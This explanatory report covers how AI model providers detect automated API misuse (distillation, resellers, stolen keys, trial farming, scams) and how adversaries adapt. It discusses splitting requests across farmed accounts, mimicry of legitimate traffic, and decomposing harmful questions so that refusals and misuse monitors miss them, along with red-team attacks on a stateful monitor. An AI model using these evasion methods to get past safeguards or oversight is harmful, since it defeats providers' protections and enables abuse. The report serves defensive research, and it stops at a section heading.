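# Detecting automated misuse of AI model APIs: server-side analytics, client-side checks and how adversaries adapt

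## Automated misuse of a model API and the places where it can be observed

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules by which one program asks another for a service. Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to them through APIs. A customer's program sends text (the prompt) over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return its response. Software firms build these calls into their products, and other customers use them for bulk work such as sorting documents or checking code. Some customers use scripts to send requests for purposes the provider forbids, at volumes no person could type. Because legitimate customers also automate their calls, a provider cannot identify misuse just by detecting automation.

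### Accounts, keys and tokens

Anthropic's *API overview*, which covers the company's Claude models, describes an arrangement typical of the industry. A customer opens an account on a web page called the Console and creates an API key there, a long secret string that the customer's program attaches to each request. Anyone who has the key can make requests, and the customer's account is billed for them.

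Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of four characters of English per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. Customers pay for the tokens they send and the tokens the model generates, including those a reasoning model uses internally before its visible answer.

Automated use of a model API is normal. The standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allow one organisation between 1,000 and 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier, and let it submit batches of 100,000 requests. A person typing a prompt every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than eleven days to enter one such batch.

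The same companies also sell chat subscriptions to individuals, under the opposite rule on automation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) likewise forbid ChatGPT users from extracting output automatically or programmatically, and put the company's APIs under separate business terms. Good evidence that a caller is a script is therefore usually evidence of a breach on a chat page, but not on an API, where the provider has to work out what the script is for and who is behind it.

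### The main forms of misuse

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Illicit distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, and the company attributes several of these to named Chinese laboratories.

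Proxy resellers sell access to a model by passing their customers' requests through a pool of accounts. In China these services are commonly called transfer stations, and their customers include people in places where the provider does not sell access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid API customers from reselling the service, and Anthropic reports that some resellers also keep copies of the traffic and sell them to laboratories as training data.

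Security firms call the use of stolen API keys LLMjacking (from "large language model"). The key's owner is billed for the thief's usage. IBM's podcast episode *LLMjacking* describes a small startup whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. The thief also benefits from the owner's good reputation. In one case that Anthropic describes, a criminal group used a single stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

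People who farm free credits repeatedly sign up for trials with no intention of paying. Lin and Wang write in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that the payments company Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months, preventing an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 a trial, so the losses matter only when there are many such trials.

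Scammers and spammers use models to write to many victims at once. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps, designed to defraud their users, whose operators accessed Claude through many throwaway organisations.

These activities share infrastructure. Most of the dating-app accounts were affiliated with proxy networks, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single account may therefore serve several purposes.

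### One request, from the caller's program to the model and back

A request begins in the client program, which may be one of the provider's software kits, a command-line tool or the caller's own code. This program could record details such as the type of device, the operating system and the rhythm of key presses, but the caller decides what runs on the machine. The Claude API requires only a few headers, the labelled lines at the top of a web request, which state the key, the API version and the format of the content. Anthropic's software kits add these headers automatically, but any other program can write the same lines and get the same service, so an ordinary request does not prove which program sent it. Web browsers add a header that names the site a request came from, and according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the API refuses requests with this header from organisations that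 have certain settings. This rule distinguishes browsers from back-end servers but does not detect malicious intent.

The request then crosses the internet to the network edge, the outermost machines that accept traffic for the provider. Anthropic uses Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Cloudflare rejects oversized requests before they reach the API servers. At the edge, the provider and its contractor can record the request's network address, size and arrival time, and how the caller's software opened the encrypted connection, all in logs they control. The request must carry an address for the reply, but the caller chooses the route, so that address may belong to a relay. A residential proxy, for instance, sends traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households.

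Some requests reach Claude through cloud platforms from Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of Anthropic's own API. In some of these arrangements, such as Amazon Bedrock, the partner operates the platform and handles identity and billing, so it presumably holds the best records of both. This matters because the fraudulent networks that Anthropic describes spread their traffic across its own API and third-party clouds.

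Next the servers read the key and look up the organisation it belongs to. Each request gets a unique number, which is returned in the response with the organisation's identifier, so the provider can tie every call to an account. The provider can then check the account's registration details, age, usage history and payments. The provider and its payment processor control these records, and the processor may know more than the provider does. Lin and Wang explain that Stripe can tell whether a card has been used for free trials at other businesses and whether those trials ever led to a successful charge. The caller cannot edit these records but supplied much of the information in them, perhaps using a false name and somebody else's card. If the key was stolen, the account record accurately describes the victim rather than the caller.

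The account is also where the provider applies a rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens that one account, key or address may use in a period. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation and gives new organisations lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. The monthly spending cap rises from $500 on the lowest of its three standard tiers to $200,000 on the highest. Because these limits apply to each organisation separately, a person who controls a hundred organisations can exceed them in total. This makes account farming attractive, which means creating, buying or stealing many accounts so that limits and bans on any one of them matter little.

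After these checks, the model processes the prompt and generates a response. The provider's servers handle both texts in full and count their tokens, and the provider can run classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, on them. The caller can vary the wording, but a prompt meant to produce scam messages has to ask for them somehow. Much misuse, however, reads like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which any consultancy might send. Some customers also have zero data retention agreements, so the provider can examine their content as it passes through but has little text to review later.

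The data-analyst prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow capability. An analyst can see such a pattern only by examining the records of all accounts together. Cross-account linking groups accounts that share payment methods, network addresses, timing or prompt patterns, so that the provider can judge them as one actor. Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* makes the same point about sign-ups, where each account may look legitimate by itself and only the attributes it shares with others connect it to the group. The provider controls this analysis and callers cannot inspect it, although an operator with enough money can try to share as little as possible between accounts. No single provider has all the relevant records, because rival developers, cloud companies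 and card processors hold the rest, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with some of them.

The provider's records end when the response returns to the caller's machine. The text may then go into a spreadsheet, a training set or a message to someone on a dating app. These uses look the same from the server, so the provider has to infer the purpose from earlier activity.

### Server-side analytics and client-side checks

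Server-side analytics examines the request, account, payment and network data that the provider records on its own systems. It covers every point on a request's route except the client program. Simple versions, such as filters for forbidden content, check one request at a time. Stateful detection evaluates each request together with earlier ones from the same account, and cross-account linking extends the comparison to the histories of all accounts.

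A client-side check is a test that runs in the caller's browser, app or command-line tool and reports its result to the provider. Examples include puzzles meant to tell people from bots and scripts that look for signs of an automated browser. A more demanding type is attestation, a signed statement that a request comes from a particular unmodified program or device. A bare API call can arrive without any such check, because the customer's own program need not include one. Client-side checks are easier to use at sign-up, where customers open accounts and create keys on a web page, and in the provider's own apps and tools.

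Many commercial systems combine client-side checks with server-side analytics. A script on a sign-up page collects details of the browser and device, called a device fingerprint, and sends them to a server, where a statistical model turns them into a risk score. Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, scores device data along with data about the card and its payment history. The caller cannot alter the scoring but does control the machine that supplies the device data, and false readings are scored in the same way as true ones. It therefore seems most useful to classify evidence by where it originates rather than where the score is computed. The device fingerprint then counts as a client-side check and the card's history as server-side analytics, even when one score combines them. A network address also counts as server-side evidence, because the provider records it directly.

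### Measuring a detector

A detector, in either layer, flags some accounts and passes the rest. Its true-positive rate is the share of abusive accounts that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and this is the number that matters to a provider about to ban somebody. (One can define all of these for requests instead of accounts, and the results may differ a good deal.)

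Precision depends on how common abuse is in the first place, the base rate. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, and that a detector catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative; they describe no actual provider. Among a million accounts there are 100 abusers, of whom the detector flags 90. There are also 999,900 legitimate accounts, and 0.1% of them is about 1,000. The detector has raised some 1,090 flags, and 90 of them are right, which is a precision of about 8%. In general, with base rate *b*, true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*:

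precision = *t* × *b* / (*t* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The formula shows what is worth improving:

| Base rate of abuse | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 6 | 90% | 0.1% | 99% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth reduces the share of alarms that are false far more than catching every abuser does. Systems that watch networks for intruders have the same problem, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor. *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture, gives an example in which 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector classifies 90% of both hostile and harmless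 traffic correctly. About 92% of the alarms are then false. Abuse is a hundred times as common in this example as in the one above, but the false-positive rate is also a hundred times as high, so the share of false alarms is about the same.

The last row of the table is plausible. Stripe says that 1 in 6 registrations at AI companies come from bad actors it already knows, and that Radar blocks fraudulent free trials with 95% precision. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they suggest that the base-rate problem is much milder at the sign-up page of a company with a free trial than among long-established paying accounts. The same detector could therefore be excellent at sign-up and useless for established accounts.

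Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor substitute for these measures. In the worked example, a detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate. Lin and Wang report that Radar predicts abusive behaviour with 90% accuracy, but a customer cannot work out from that figure alone how many honest users it would turn away.

Outside the laboratory, a provider can estimate precision by having staff review the accounts it flagged, but it can only guess at the true-positive rate, the share of abusers it caught, because it does not know how many it missed. Published counts of banned accounts do not show this rate.

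A provider can still use a detector with 8% precision if it does not ban accounts on a flag alone. It can apply a second test to only the flagged accounts. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real abusers and about 1 of the 1,000 innocent customers, raising precision to nearly 99%. Providers do something like this when they ask only suspicious accounts to prove who they are. Anthropic, for example, can require identity verification after signals such as apparent resale, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. However, the two detectors' errors may not be independent. A legitimate firm whose staff all connect through one network address, pay with virtual cards and send thousands of near-identical prompts may well trigger both detectors for the same innocent reasons.

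## What theory says each layer can and cannot detect

### The untrusted client

A client-side check is useful as a second test only if the suspect cannot choose its result, but it runs on the suspect's own machine. For example, a script on a sign-up page might measure mouse movements and send the provider a score. Whoever controls the machine can read the script, change it, or write a different program that sends a good score without measuring anything. The provider receives only the message, which looks the same whether the score is real or faked. Disguising the code makes faking a score harder, but the machine must still contain everything needed to produce an acceptable answer, and a patient adversary can find it.

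MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats reliance on client-side checks as a design flaw. In its example, a server relies on the client program to log a user in before sending a change of address. An attacker deletes the login step from the program and sends the change anyway. MITRE's remedy is to repeat every client-side check on the server. A server can recheck a password, but it cannot independently check whether a person is at the keyboard, because its only information about that comes from the client. MITRE still sees some use in client-side checks, since input that the genuine client would have rejected may be a sign of an attack. These checks can therefore provide good evidence of tampering but little assurance that there was none.

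### Attestation

Attestation is meant to solve this problem by using a signing key that the device's owner cannot reach. A protected part of the device holds the key and uses it to sign a report about the software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) states that in many cases the owner must not be able to modify or extract the keys, because an owner who could do so could forge reports.

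Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how this works in App Attest, the company's system for apps:

1. The app asks the device to create a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays behind the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip, which signs data for the app without revealing the key.
2. The provider's server sends the app a challenge, a random value that it uses only once.
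3. The app obtains an attestation, signed by Apple, that covers the public key, the challenge and the app's identity.
4. The server checks that the signature leads back to Apple's root certificate, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the identity is that of the provider's own app. It then stores the public key.
5. For later requests, the app signs the request and a new challenge with the private key. The server verifies the signature with the stored public key and checks that a counter in the message has risen since the last one.

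The challenge and the counter prevent an attacker from recording a valid answer and sending it again.

According to Apple, a valid signature shows that a request came from a genuine Apple device running the genuine app and that nobody altered its content on the way. It does not show the user's intent, so the owner of a real phone can still type scam prompts into the real app or build a machine that taps the screen. One compromised device can also act as a broker, signing requests for many modified copies of an app. To help developers notice this, Apple supplies a fraud metric. *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes it as an approximate count of the different attested keys on a device over 30 days. Even with attestation, a developer needs server records to catch such a broker.

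Attestation rarely fits a model API, because most callers are programs on rented servers. App Attest covers Apple's platforms, including Macs from macOS 27, but a rented Linux machine has no Secure Enclave. Some server processors can attest to the program they are running, but the provider needs a description of the approved program to compare with the report, and it has none for code that customers write. If customers could register their code, a distiller could register a script too. Attestation makes more sense when the provider wrote the client, such as a phone app or a coding tool, because the provider already has a description of that program.

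Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that device attestation on the open web would let hardware manufacturers decide which software people may use. Google abandoned a proposal of this kind, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Despite its objection to attestation on the open web, Mozilla includes an App Attest client in the code of Firefox for iOS, and its comments in that code mention a proxy for language models.

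### How much one request can reveal

The provider's records are harder to falsify, but they may contain too little information. There is a statistical limit to what any detector can infer from them.

We can model each request, together with whatever the provider records about it, as a random draw from a probability distribution, *P* if the request is legitimate and *Q* if it is abusive. The total variation distance between them, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of requests. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no request could come from both.

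A test on one request amounts to a set of requests that it flags. The true-positive rate is the probability of that set under *Q*, and the false-positive rate is its probability under *P*. The gap between the two cannot be larger than the largest possible gap, so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

A better classifier cannot exceed this limit unless the provider records something new. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test can reach the limit by flagging whatever is more probable under *Q* than under *P*.

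Suppose that 50% of legitimate requests and 57% of abusive ones ask the model for step-by-step reasoning, and that they are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is 0.07. A detector that flagged every such request would catch 57% of the abuse but also flag half of the legitimate requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the true-positive rate is 7.1%, but the best test achieves only 0.11%, barely more than the 0.1% expected from flagging requests at random.

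Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this kind of limit to argue that detectors of machine-written text would get worse as models imitated people better, because imitation reduces the total variation distance between human and machine text. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one sample. If two distributions differ at all, the distance between batches drawn from them approaches 1 as the batches grow. In one of their experiments, a simple detector's score rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine-written sample above a random human one. Both papers are about who wrote a text, not why somebody sent a request, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions.

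### How evidence accumulates

The speed at which a batch becomes recognisable depends on another measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of legitimate from abusive traffic:

*D* = sum over all possible requests *x* of *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of request *x* in legitimate and abusive traffic. *D* is the average weight of evidence from one legitimate request that the traffic is legitimate rather than abusive. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

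A result called Stein's lemma, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, set out and refine, connects *D* to the errors of a detector. Take *n* independent requests from one source, fix the false-positive rate, and use the best possible test. When *n* is large, the chance of missing an abuser is roughly

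miss rate ≈ exp(−*n* × *D*)

where exp(−*n* × *D*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*n* × *D*. The step-by-step example has a *D* of about 0.01. With 460 requests the formula gives exp(−4.6), a miss rate of about 1%. With 4 requests it gives exp(−0.04), or 96%.

An adversary can exploit this by splitting 460 requests across 115 accounts, with 4 from each. A provider that judges each account separately then learns almost nothing. Linking the accounts lets it judge all 460 requests together, which is the main theoretical reason for cross-account linking.

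The figure of 460 is optimistic, however, because the formula ignores how strict the false-positive rate is. Lungu and Kontoyiannis give an example with 50 yes-or-no observations, where "yes" has a probability of 60% under *P* and 25% under *Q*. The formula predicts a miss rate of about one in a million. At a false-positive rate of 0.14%, the lowest rate that any test can achieve is in fact 1.4%. The step-by-step example needs a similar correction (the larger batches here use the normal approximation to the binomial distribution):

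| Requests judged together | False-positive rate | Lowest possible miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 460 | 24% | 1% |
| 460 | 1% | 25% |
| 460 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.1% | 1% |

A provider that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore needs about 1,500 requests rather than 460. At 4 requests per account, it would have to link 375 accounts.

These calculations also assume that requests are independent, but real ones often are not. A customer who sorts documents may send the same template thousands of times, and the provider learns hardly anything new from the thousandth copy. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that more samples are needed when the dependence is stronger. But repetition can also help the provider, as it did with Anthropic's data-analyst prompt, and a calculation that treats every request separately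 misses that evidence.

Honest customers also differ from one another, so *P* is a mixture. A tutoring company might have good reasons to ask for step-by-step reasoning in 57% of its requests. Collecting more requests reduces errors due to chance, but in this case it would only make the detector more likely to misclassify the company as an abuser.

Linking accounts can also introduce errors. If half of the requests in a linked group come from innocent customers who share a network address, 53.5% of the group's requests are for step-by-step reasoning. *D* then falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, and the provider needs about four times as many requests for detection. It is also safer to form groups from evidence other than the prompts, such as payments, because a provider that searches millions of accounts for groups with similar prompts will find some by coincidence.

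### Rate limits and the number of accounts

A rate limit avoids the statistical problem because the provider does not have to decide who is abusive. It only has to count.

A common design is the token bucket. (The tokens in the bucket are permits to make a request, not the fragments of text that a model processes.) Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* permits and gains *r* new ones a minute until it is full. Each request uses up one permit, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. The customer can send a short burst but cannot exceed the average rate for long. Over *T* minutes, one account can make at most

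*B* + *r* × *T*

requests. With a bucket of 1,000 permits and 1,000 new ones a minute, that comes to 61,000 in an hour.

Each account has its own bucket, so *N* accounts can make *N* × (*B* + *r* × *T*) requests. A hundred accounts could make 6.1 million in the same hour. Setting the limits much lower would hurt large customers who have a single account. The adversary could make up the difference by opening more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open them.

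### Limits on anonymous users

A provider normally has to recognise a customer to count their requests, but anonymous credentials let it enforce a limit without knowing who is asking. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI services that deal with personal health as one case where this would be useful.

The best-known system is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains. The user's program generates a random string, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer. The issuer signs the disguised string without being able to read it, and signs only a limited number per user, such as 100 an hour. The program then removes the disguise, which leaves a token made up of the original string and a valid signature on it. The program sends this token with a request, and the receiving server checks that the signature is valid and that the string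 has not been used before. Neither the issuer nor the server can tell which user received the token.

Cloudflare identifies three drawbacks of these tokens. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. A user cannot safely spend the same token at several sites, because the sites could use it to link the visits. Nobody can cancel tokens that a user already holds, so an abuser who has been caught can keep spending them.

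Anonymous Credit Tokens, one of the proposed successors, deal with the last problem by putting a hidden counter in the credential. At each request, the server lowers the counter and issues a replacement credential, which it can withhold to cut off an abuser. The user has to wait for each replacement before making the next request, which is awkward for bulk work. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring the system to limit AI agents. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials would have allowed many requests at once. A standards working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) worked on the design but gave up on it in July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would keep users anonymous against quantum computers, according to the document history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass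 Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026).

In STAR, a sealed area of the server's own processor reads the credentials, and the server's operator sees only one-time identifiers that it cannot connect to a person. Akama and colleagues measured about 13,900 requests per second on each processor core, so speed need not be an obstacle. But under their security proof, an adversary with *N* registrations and a limit of *K* requests each can make *K* × *N* requests, as with token buckets. They assume that some other system prevents one person from registering twice.

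Mozilla says that a rate limit makes sense only if it depends on a scarce resource, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a piece of hardware. Its proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let a site accept several such resources without learning which of them a visitor has. The site would therefore have to give all newcomers the same initial access, in practice the level that suits the weakest resource. An adversary would presumably use whichever accepted resource was cheapest.

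Anonymity also removes the evidence used to link accounts. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) acknowledges that abuse controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous authentication. A model provider that fully adopted anonymous credentials could still cap volume but would lose its best method of detecting abuse spread over many accounts. Because a paid API has to bill somebody, these systems seem better suited to free services and to websites that AI agents visit.

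### What a request costs the adversary

Since extra accounts defeat most of these limits, the useful question is how much they cost. A simple model gives the adversary's cost per request:

cost per request = (*A* + *R*) / *M*

*A* is the price of an account, *R* is the cost of running it (such as proxy connections and any model fees), and *M* is the number of requests it serves before the provider bans it. In an invented example, an account costs $5 to buy and $1 to run. Studies of the account market report real prices.

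| Requests served before a ban | Cost per request |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | $1.50 |
| 460 | 1.3 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.06 cents |

Spreading requests thinly across accounts is therefore expensive. If running costs stay at $1 an account, 460 requests cost $6 from a single account and $690 from 115 accounts. A scammer who expects to earn a few cents from each message could afford $6 but not $690. Linking the accounts hurts the adversary further, because a provider that recognises the group can ban all 115 at once, including those that have sent only a request or two.

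The provider can raise the cost by making accounts harder to get, which increases *A*, or by banning them sooner, which reduces *M*. A rate limit also caps *M* at *B* + *r* × *T* requests for an account that survives for *T* minutes. The model works less well for stolen keys, because the thief's running cost may be close to zero.

The two layers affect this cost differently. To get past an ordinary client-side check, someone has to work out how to imitate it only once, and can then use the same program with every account. If that work costs $10,000 and the program serves 1,000 accounts with 460 requests each, it adds about 2 cents to each request. With 100,000 accounts, it adds 0.02 cents. The provider can change the check to make the adversary pay for this work again, but honest customers then have to update their software too. The cost of getting past hardware attestation is harder to spread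 over many accounts if the provider limits accounts per device, because the adversary then needs more devices. A ban based on server records likewise makes the adversary buy a replacement for each lost account.

### What imitation costs

An adversary can make its traffic look more ordinary instead of buying more accounts. The simplest form of this behavioural mimicry is to mix the requests it wants with copies of legitimate ones. If the requests it wants are a share *w* of the total, the total variation distance falls in proportion to *w*, and *D* falls roughly in proportion to *w*².

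In the step-by-step example, an adversary who sets *w* to 10% reduces *D* from 0.01 to about 0.0001. By the simple exponential formula, the provider then needs 46,000 requests instead of 460 to reduce the miss rate to 1%. Those requests give the adversary 4,600 useful answers, ten times as many as before. The adversary also pays for 41,400 answers it did not want, so each useful answer costs ten times as much in model fees.

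To stay hidden indefinitely, the adversary must keep the evidence against it, *n* × *D*, below some fixed level however many requests it sends, so *w* has to shrink as *n* grows. If that level is the evidence from 4 undisguised requests, the adversary can include about 43 wanted requests among 460, or about 430 among 46,000, so a hundred times as much traffic gets it only ten times as many useful answers.

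Researchers who study covert radio communication call this pattern the square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proved that, to keep an observer unsure whether it sent anything, a sender hiding a signal in background noise can send at most a number of bits proportional to the square root of the number of times it uses the channel. The comparison is inexact because the radio sender knows a good deal about the noise, whereas an adversary on an API sees only its own requests and has to guess what everyone else's look like.

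Imitation can also be much cheaper than this. A proxy reseller has real customers, whose ordinary requests bring in money and hide the abusive ones. Other adversaries want answers to questions that honest customers also ask. A distiller who needs good explanations of ordinary programming problems hardly has to disguise the text, since *P* and *Q* are already close. In that case the provider has to rely on volume, timing, payments and the connections between accounts.

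## Experiments on detecting misuse from server-side query records

### Image classifiers

Researchers first tried using query histories to detect misuse of image classifiers, models that take a picture through an API and return a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Some adversaries wanted to copy a classifier by training a substitute on its labels, which is called model extraction. Illicit distillation is the counterpart for language models. Other adversaries wanted adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier return the wrong label. Both attacks took many queries, which tended to look unusual when viewed together.

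*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured how much each image from a client differed from the client's other images. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks known at the time used few real images and generated the rest, which distorted the curve. PRADA caught all of those attacks with no false positives, but it worked less well when adversaries had many real images. In the *D-ADD* (2025) experiments, PRADA could not reliably distinguish benign queries from those of a later attack that sends images from another public collection.

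Chen, Carlini and Wagner worked on adversarial examples in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Someone who cannot see inside a classifier has to find such a picture by trial and error, so each query closely resembles earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes how their detector uses this. In outline:

1. The server converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures have similar lists. It stores these in a buffer.
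2. Once the buffer holds *k* pictures, the server finds the *k* stored pictures closest to each new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the server flags the account and starts a new buffer.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 0.2. The server stores an account's first three pictures without checking them. The fourth picture's distances from those three are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.09, which average 0.08, so the server flags the account. A customer sorting holiday photographs might have distances of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7, and would pass because the average is 0.9. The server would wrongly flag a customer who uploaded nearly identical frames from a security camera. Each flag requires four queries, so an account that sends only three is never flagged. An attacker can therefore evade this detector by farming accounts, unless the buffer covers several accounts.

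*Blacklight* (2020), by Li and colleagues, replaced the distances with compact fingerprints that a server can match quickly. Attacks needed thousands of queries to succeed, and it often detected them after a handful. In tests against idealised attackers with nearly perfect information about the classifier, it caught 100% of one type and 81% of another. With all such detectors, a looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), by Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, derived formal limits for this trade-off.

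Feng and colleagues then designed attacks specifically to get past the detectors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), they report that four stateful defences, including Chen's detector and Blacklight, were highly vulnerable, and that the attacks still had a high success rate against several modified versions. Blacklight's designers had found it robust against several kinds of adaptive attacker, but they had evidently not anticipated attacks like these. A fair test needs somebody who understands how the detector decides and is trying to beat it, preferably not the person who built it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the adaptive attack succeeds against a newer detector only by adding so much noise that it defeats its own purpose, but the detector's designers ran that test themselves.

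### Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

Searching for near-duplicate queries is a poor way to detect misuse of language models. Someone assembling a phishing kit can ask for a login page in one conversation and an email in another. These requests don't resemble each other, and neither looks criminal.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem. The adversary has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts and combines the strong model's answers. Measuring how much the strong model helps required questions that strong models refuse, weak models get wrong and a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions met these criteria. When asked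 directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly, because it refused nearly all. With the questions split up, the adversary got 45% to 51% right. The parts were much harder for classifiers to recognise than jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to talk a model out of refusing. Splitting a question further made each part look more innocent.

The provider therefore has to find the related conversations among millions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system that uses AI models to summarise conversations and cluster similar ones, so that staff can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Clustering could in principle group accounts that are doing the same job. But Clio drops small clusters to protect privacy, for example those with fewer than 50 chats (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). A small campaign could therefore be missing from its output.

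Reclustering all past traffic for every request would also be too slow to stop an attack in progress. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a faster version. A small monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the server compares the request with summaries of existing clusters instead of every old conversation. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material from different accounts, a language model reads the worst of it together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of traffic skips this review and is delayed very little.

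The test adversary was a supervising program that gave pieces of hacking exercises to models in separate accounts. Brown and colleagues hid these conversations among harmless coding and web-browsing traffic and counted a campaign as caught once the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
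| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The advantage is real but modest, and even the harder setting favors the detector because harmful conversations are relatively common in it. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would disrupt about 400 innocent conversations. At a provider where harmful conversations are a hundred times rarer, the same rate would disrupt about 40,000 innocent conversations for the same number of harmful ones.

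Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full access to its workings, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread one attack across several neighbouring clusters and delay its detection. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to compare each request with a set of related clusters. The revised monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs. It flagged new attempts more often when it had already processed more related activity from other sessions.

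*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measures how much memory helps detect an adversary who stays within one account. In 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while one that read the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%. The paper's own system, also called Magnet, caught 75.0%. It keeps a checklist of the harmful components each user has obtained and flags a user who has enough of them for a known type of attack. Flooding the history with copies of one attack session lowered the 20-message detector's rate from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet's rate fell from 73% to 66%.

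About 95% of the flags from all three detectors were correct, but Isak and Dressman used a balanced set of cases. If half of those cases were attacks, Magnet's false-positive rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, with one attacker per 10,000 users, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Magnet also requires an expert to list the components of an attack in advance, and it cannot track users who change accounts.

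### Distillation queries in a stream of traffic

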